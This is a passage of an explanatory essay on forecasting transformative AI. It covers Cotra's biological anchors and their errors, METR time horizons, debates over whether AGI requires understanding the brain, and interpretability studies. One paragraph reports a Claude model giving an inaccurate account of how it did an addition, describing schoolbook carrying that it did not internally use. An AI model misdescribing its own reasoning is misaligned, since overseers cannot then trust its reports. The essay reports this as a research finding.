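F is the FLOP needed for the machine to process as much experience as a person has in one second. Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by ten because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than a brain. P is the number of parameters. Based on existing networks, she estimated that a machine with this much computing power would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

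The last part, K × P^α, is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. Cotra estimated K and α from machine-learning theory and experiments.

H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience the machine needs before it can tell whether a change to its behaviour helped. A program predicting the next word finds out almost at once. A program learning to plan a career might have to wait years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Suppose it is 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. Her typical figure for the medium horizon then implies about 10¹⁴ examples:

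10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as an enormous search that eventually found the human brain. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation. She assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

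10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead, which is 10,000 times too high. The mistake hardly affects his argument, because on Cotra's assumptions either figure would be out of reach until well after 2050.

Sempere raises a more serious objection, that repeating evolution would require a simulated world, just as a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. The game *Minecraft* takes about 500 billion FLOP/s to run, which is negligible beside the 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the worms. But a world with a realistic atmosphere and oceans could take more than the worms do. Nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be, or how much luckier than average evolution was on Earth.

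Most of those nematodes aren't our ancestors either, so the anchor counts a great deal of computing that did nothing to produce people.

### From computation to a date

The rest of Cotra's model asks when anyone could afford this much training. It starts in 2025 and multiplies together three trends:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so each dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year.
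- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, or grows 1.41 times a year.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, a gain of about 1.32 times a year.

1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 times a year

The product is the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Each trend has a limit. Spending stops growing at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP, prices level off after falling a millionfold, and algorithms stop improving at a point that differs between anchors.

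For any year t, the model then calculates

P(TAI by t) = sum over anchors of weight × P(training is affordable by t)

The result was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A rough calculation gives the same date. In 2020 the largest language model, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The weighted average of the exponents in the table gives about 10³⁵ FLOP, which is 10¹² times as much. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes about 30 years.

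### What went wrong?

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated the model to let AI speed up AI research, which brought the model's median forward to 2043. To many forecasters, 2050 now looks late. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, based on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

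The computation used in training had grown by 3.6 times a year, not far from what they expected. Algorithms had improved much faster:

3.6 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7 times a year

Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous early network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't directly optimise a machine that nobody has built. Even 1.7 would have been too low because, Alexander explains, easy tasks such as matching AlexNet leave less room for improvement than hard tasks at the frontier.

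Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the same point early on. She spent most of her time estimating the computation needed, with estimates that covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends that turned them into dates. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, argued that such a complicated model could depend on just one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that the model's forecasts were overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed.

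Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year in total. That is higher than the 2.5 implied by Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, partly because she expected a burst of spending before then. The time needed to close a gap is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

| Growth in effective compute | Years to close a gap of 10¹² | Shift if the training requirement is wrong by 1,000 times |
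|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 30.2 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6 times a year | 21.6 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 11.7 | 2.9 years |

If growth continues from 2020 at 10.7 times a year, the gap closes around the end of 2031. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. At 10.7 times a year, a millionfold error in the training requirement would move the date by less than six years, so the forecast depends much more on how fast engineers make progress than on how much computing a brain does.

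A mistake about the brain affects the forecast more than the last column suggests. Cotra used bees to argue that brains and machines need similar amounts of computation. Shor checked this claim and estimated that a classifier needs a thousand times less computation than a bee. According to *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, putting that ratio into the model moves the median forecast from 2050 to 2035.

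The shift is so large because a smaller network also needs fewer training examples. If α is 0.8, making both F and P a thousand times smaller reduces the training requirement by

1,000 × 1,000^0.8 ≈ 250,000 times

At 2.5 times a year, that saves nearly 14 years. With the corrected ratio of about 20, the saving is about six years.

### Can a brain show what a machine needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can't infer what one needs from what the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the old calculations irrelevant.

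According to *Bio Anchors*, a repost of Alexander's first review, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had erred by leaving out training. He guessed that the right anchor lay between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which a brain learns as much as it can from limited experience. New methods would make machine learning more like childhood learning and reduce the computation needed.

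*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions Cotra didn't make. Her model estimates when it will become affordable to train a huge network with familiar methods. Someone might find a cheaper route first, so her estimate is closer to a loose upper limit on the date than to a prediction of how transformative AI will arrive.

In the retrospective, Alexander answers that the new methods haven't been needed. Since 2020, AI has improved mostly through more computation and gradually better algorithms, as Cotra's model assumed. The main surprise came in 2024, when companies began having models use much more computation on reasoning before they answer. He doesn't think this change was big enough to invalidate Cotra's approach, but he accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect TAI sooner than 2050.

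Some readers replied that having models think before answering is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Others defended Cotra, pointing out that long periods of thinking soon cost more than hiring a person, so they can't replace larger training runs for long.

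The critics also objected to averaging the anchors. Averaging several measurements of the same thing can cancel out their errors, but it doesn't help if the estimates have nothing to do with what a machine needs. To the critics, the nematodes suggested that Cotra's estimates had this problem. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast. The weighted average of 10³⁵ is close to the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴. The forecast therefore depends little on the nematodes, but the medium-horizon figure could still be wrong.

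The progress since 2020 is good evidence that effective compute helps to predict what machines can do, but it isn't evidence for Cotra's figure of 10³⁵ FLOP in particular. At 10.7 times a year, six years of growth covers only about half of the twelve orders of magnitude, so nobody can yet check whether 10³⁵ is enough. The corrected model's date of about 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but those are also untested.

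### Forecasts that don't start from brains

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, works from what AI systems can already do. It uses time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. This differs from Cotra's horizon length, since a model can learn from predicting one word at a time and still complete a task that takes a person hours.

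Astral Codex Ten reports the group's guess that AI will start seriously speeding up its own improvement when the horizon reaches a few weeks to a few months. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. If we treat 16 hours as the starting point and count a month of work as 167 hours, the time to reach a one-month horizon is

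log₂(167 / 16) × 4 to 4.5 months ≈ 14 to 15 months

That would be around the middle of 2027, and a three-month horizon would follow around the end of that year. These dates are a simple extrapolation, not the project's own forecast. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its tasks are tidier than most real work. A system could also speed up AI research without being able to do most other jobs.

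The Forecasting Research Institute collects people's forecasts instead of basing forecasts on brain size. Hadshar and the institute compared the forecasts from one of its tournaments with the inputs to Cotra's model. The biggest source of disagreement was how quickly spending on computation would grow, which is unrelated to brains.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

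Their median is almost the same as Cotra's 2020 median, but their definition is harder to meet. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. An AI that transformed the economy but was a mediocre judge or therapist could meet Cotra's definition but not theirs. The definitions don't fully explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

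## Does building human-level machines require explaining the brain?

The argument from the worm depends on its fourth premise, that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence without explaining human cognition. If engineers can skip the explanation, biologists' trouble explaining the worm's 302 neurons is little evidence of when such a machine will arrive. Only one of Allen and Greaves's three routes depends on understanding the brain in detail. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people could copy a brain from scans without understanding it, although research on the worm has shown that they would at least have to know how the brain's cells behave. Engineers have mostly taken the remaining route, building machines from scratch.

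### Aircraft and birds

Engineers built aircraft before anyone could fully explain how birds fly, and there is still no comprehensive theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo notes in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that early observers, few of whom realised that air can rise, saw buzzards soar without flapping and guessed that the birds drew some mysterious lift from the air.

Kokotajlo thinks engines determined when people would fly. According to figures an assistant collected on old engines, powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He argues that even a crude design would have flown with engines 100 times better. He thinks size and training time play the same role for neural networks. Enlarging a bad design may not fix it, but more computing power makes it easier to find a design that works.

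He also argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that a machine must be complex. A brain ten times larger would need far more food and might not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had reason to add instincts and specialised circuits instead. We would therefore expect to find an intricate brain in either case:

P(intricate brain | a large, simple network would do) ≈ P(intricate brain | it wouldn't)

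If the two probabilities are nearly equal, seeing the brain's intricacy hardly changes the odds. Someone who thinks a feature of the brain is an obstacle to AI has to show that machines need that feature and that engineers won't find it soon.

Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence, and he hasn't checked whether other inventions with a model in nature went the same way. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* adds that the Wright brothers studied birds, helped to develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment mattered, but thinks they decided who flew first, not in which decade. In any case, the Wrights needed only a partial theory of wings, not an understanding of how a buzzard's muscles, nerves and feathers work together. Anyone could also see whether their machine had left the ground, whereas AI researchers often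 lack such a clear test of success.

### Finding the learning rule without explaining the adult brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives a more specific reason why a builder might need only a small part of the explanation. His argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* and a later series of essays comes to roughly this:

1. An adult brain consists of innate machinery, including rules for learning, and everything those rules have stored.
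2. The stored part is enormous and differs from person to person.
3. A machine can learn its own contents, so engineers only have to supply the machinery for learning.
4. Even then, they need to know what useful thing the machinery does, not how living cells manage to do it.
5. Something useful to an animal exploits some regularity in the world, so people should be able to describe it and write a program that does the same.

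Artificial networks already show how different the learning rule is from its product. During training, a program repeatedly changes each connection strength, or weight, w by

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

L measures the network's error, ∂L/∂w is how much the error grows as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. Practical versions add refinements, but the rule still fits on a few lines. GPT-3 learned 175 billion weights this way, too many for anyone to write by hand. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes.

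The fourth step is to distinguish a mechanism from its function. Byrnes's example is the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. After decades of work, biologists still can't fully explain how its cells produce their rhythms, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes also describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson let a computer evolve a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit worked partly through stray electrical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Someone could build another circuit to do the same job without understanding those effects.

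In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless to the animal, like a neural network with random weights, and become useful by learning. These parts make up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The brainstem and hypothalamus, however, work from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

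This would explain how a foal can walk within hours even if its cortex has learned very little. But newborns are hard to test. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and music also make babies stick out their tongues. By three months, a baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

Even if Byrnes is right about where learning happens, the learning algorithms might be hard to find. He says that 50,000 different ones in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still fit his hypothesis. His optimism depends on a second claim, that the whole cortex runs more or less one algorithm, though nobody has yet written that algorithm down. He points out that the cortex's three-layered and six-layered parts blend smoothly into each other, as we would expect if they ran variations of one algorithm.

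Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than a worm's nervous system. He is comparing a general theory of some human abilities, such as conversation and invention, with an explanation of every way in which a worm's neurons help it to survive. He agrees that a single worm behaviour would be easier to explain than human intelligence, but he doubts that anyone will soon explain everything that even the simplest nervous system does.

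### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into machines, which helps at first but later limits progress. He argues that search and learning, two general methods that can use more computation, eventually work better.

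In Go, for instance, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by programming in human knowledge of the game. Programs improved far more once they searched on a large scale and learned by playing themselves. Sutton thinks researchers chose the first approach because a research project is too short to benefit much from cheaper computing. If the price halves every 2.5 years, the same money buys only about twice as much computing by the end of a three-year project, but 256 times as much after 20 years.

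Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks engineers should build only the methods that can discover such contents. Byrnes draws a similar distinction, but he wants to find the brain's own methods, which Sutton doesn't require.

Sutton's history shows which methods did best, but not that they are enough for human-level intelligence. Language models also fit his argument less well than they may seem to. He wants machines that discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", but a language model learns from text in which people have recorded their discoveries, even though nobody programs them in individually.

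Sutton also says that modern vision networks keep one built-in idea, convolution, which means applying the same small filter across an entire image. That idea came partly from neuroscience, as did several others in AI:

| Idea in AI | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Artificial neurons (1943) | A simplified account of nerve cells |
| Convolution | David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats, which inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's network of 1980 |
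| Learning from errors in predicted reward | Psychologists' theories of animal learning; neuroscientists later found similar signals in dopamine neurons |
| Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate ∂L/∂w | Calculus and engineering; brains probably don't do it in the same form |
| The transformer (2017), the design behind most language models | Research on machine translation |
| Cheap computing and huge collections of text | Graphics chips for video games, and the internet |

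The borrowed ideas were simple. Fukushima could use the finding that cells in the visual cortex respond to small patches of the scene even though he did not know how a cat recognises a mouse. Neuroscience contributed little to the more recent advances in the table.

### What machines could do by late 2026

AI has progressed quickly without a theory of cognition. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. METR's time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR can't reliably measure much beyond that.

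Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that either run or don't are easy to mark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research, which is harder to mark. They took the main questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

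Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credit, and graphics processors for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research was much worse than the engineering. The original authors scored the two papers as a conference reviewer would, at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

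The reviewers might have been too harsh, because they had answered the same questions differently themselves and knew that a machine had written the papers. NeurIPS also rejects about three-quarters of submissions. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain such low marks. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. They studied only two questions, though, and companies have since released stronger models.

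The agents' poor judgement could mean that language models lack some mechanism that people have, or that the models have had less useful training in open-ended research, where nobody can mark an attempt quickly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Is something missing, and would brain research supply it?

LeCun believes language models lack a way to predict the physical world and plan in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that networks need built-in machinery for handling symbols and rules, and he still thinks making networks larger isn't enough. Byrnes doesn't consider today's language models generally intelligent either. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he sees large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own.

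Even if they are all right that something is missing, it doesn't follow that neuroscientists have to find it. LeCun is trying to build the missing part himself, and Marcus's symbols come from logic and computer science as much as from the study of brains.

Anthony Zador gives neuroscience a larger role. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he extends his argument about innate structure to people, saying that human brains have circuits ready to learn language. In his slides, he describes the genome as a bottleneck that compresses the brain's wiring diagram. His group has turned this idea into an algorithm that uses a small set of instructions to generate the weights of a much larger network. If the algorithm worked well on a large scale, machines could start with useful abilities and need fewer examples.

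Adam Marblestone and colleagues proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many cost functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. A language model in its first stage of training has only one, based on how well it predicts the next word. In Marblestone's picture, different parts of the cortex have different cost functions, which also change as the animal grows up:

total cost at age t = Σₖ wₖ(t) × Lₖ

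Each Lₖ is one measure of error, and wₖ(t) is how much it matters at age t. For example, an infant might first learn to follow faces, then use what it has learned to work out what people are looking at. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* connects this idea with Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning.

These proposals partly meet Kokotajlo's two conditions. They identify things that brains have and most machines don't, and Zador can point to how little experience an animal needs. But nobody has shown that a machine needs these things to do intellectual work. Engineers can replace innate structure with more data, or find a good set of cost functions by trial and error.

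Brain research may matter more for machines' goals than for their abilities. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Zador mainly hoped that borrowing from biology would help with alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue the goals its makers intend. Byrnes thinks that engineers could build human-level machines without understanding human social instincts, but that understanding them would be very helpful for making such machines safe.

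The fourth premise is false for many difficult intellectual tasks, because people built machines that solve mathematicians' problems without first explaining how mathematicians think. It could still be true of abilities that machines lack. Even then, engineers would probably need only a few principles from the brain, such as convolution, rather than a complete explanation of it.

### Machines that nobody can fully explain

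Engineers can read every weight in a language model, record all its activity and change any part of it, yet they can explain only a little of what it does. They wrote the learning rule, but training set the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the trained model works, much as neuroscientists do with brains.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A person's account of their own thinking can be just as unreliable, so researchers can't explain how a person or a model reaches an answer just by asking.

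A larger study appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including those it never mentions. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, h. They measured how a small change to h at layer l and position t would affect the final layer at the same or a later position t′:

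Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

They averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. In any one text, a change might make the model produce "seven" for reasons specific to that text, but averaging leaves the effects that hold generally. Multiplying h by Jₗ and passing the result through the model's own output layer gives a list of words the model is disposed to produce.

The team used this to look inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they told it to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the list contained 9 and then 7, though neither number appeared in the sentence. They also replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. It evidently uses the concept to answer questions about the language but doesn't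 need it to write in that language.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to a global workspace. In this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run unconsciously, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them for reasoning and speech. In *External commentary* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues welcome the comparison but point out differences. In the brain, signals circulate to keep a thought active, and information seems to enter the workspace suddenly. The model has little equivalent of that circulation, and it seems to hold about six ideas at once, compared with three or four in human working memory. Two of the commentators helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited the commentary on a study of its own model.

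Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another commentator, reproduced the main findings on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He thinks the method finds the variables a model uses but reveals little about how the model calculates them. In Marr's terms, the method finds part of the representation but not the algorithm. It also looks only for concepts that a single word or part of a word can express, so it misses others.

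Neuroscientists can't yet swap one thought for another in a human brain and see which abilities change. Researchers could do this in Claude, but it explained only part of Claude, which suggests that perfect access to a brain wouldn't be enough either. The results are still more encouraging than those from the microprocessor, because the researchers used a theory of the brain to decide what to look for and could then test it by changing what they found. The study is also a partial answer to Marcus, because a network seems to have learned reusable concepts that nobody built in, though these may not do everything he wants symbols to do.

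### Using AI to explain brains

AI may also help people explain brains before anyone has explained AI. Neuron tracing is the clearest example. Google's flood-filling network starts from a point inside a cell in a stack of microscope images, then repeatedly predicts which neighbouring points belong to the same cell until it has filled in the whole shape. People trained the network on cells they had traced by hand, and they can check its results against the images without knowing what its weights mean.

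People still have to correct the mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex that Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours

Even if the 80-fold reduction in work from Google's PATHFINDER carried over to a human brain, about 3.8 billion hours of work would remain, or 1.9 million years for one person working full-time. For 1,000 people to finish in ten years, software would have to reduce the remaining work almost 200-fold, which is a lot, though software has already removed most of the work once.

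Better software would speed up other parts of neuroscience much less. Laboratories need weeks to prepare tissue for expansion microscopy, and an experiment on how a mouse's memory changes over a month takes a month. Byrnes expects human-level machines to arrive before anyone can copy a person's mind, and hopes the machines will help with the copying. Such machines could also propose explanations of how people think. Scientists would have to test these explanations on living brains, for instance by checking whether they correctly predict the effects of a new drug or of stimulating a region in a new way.
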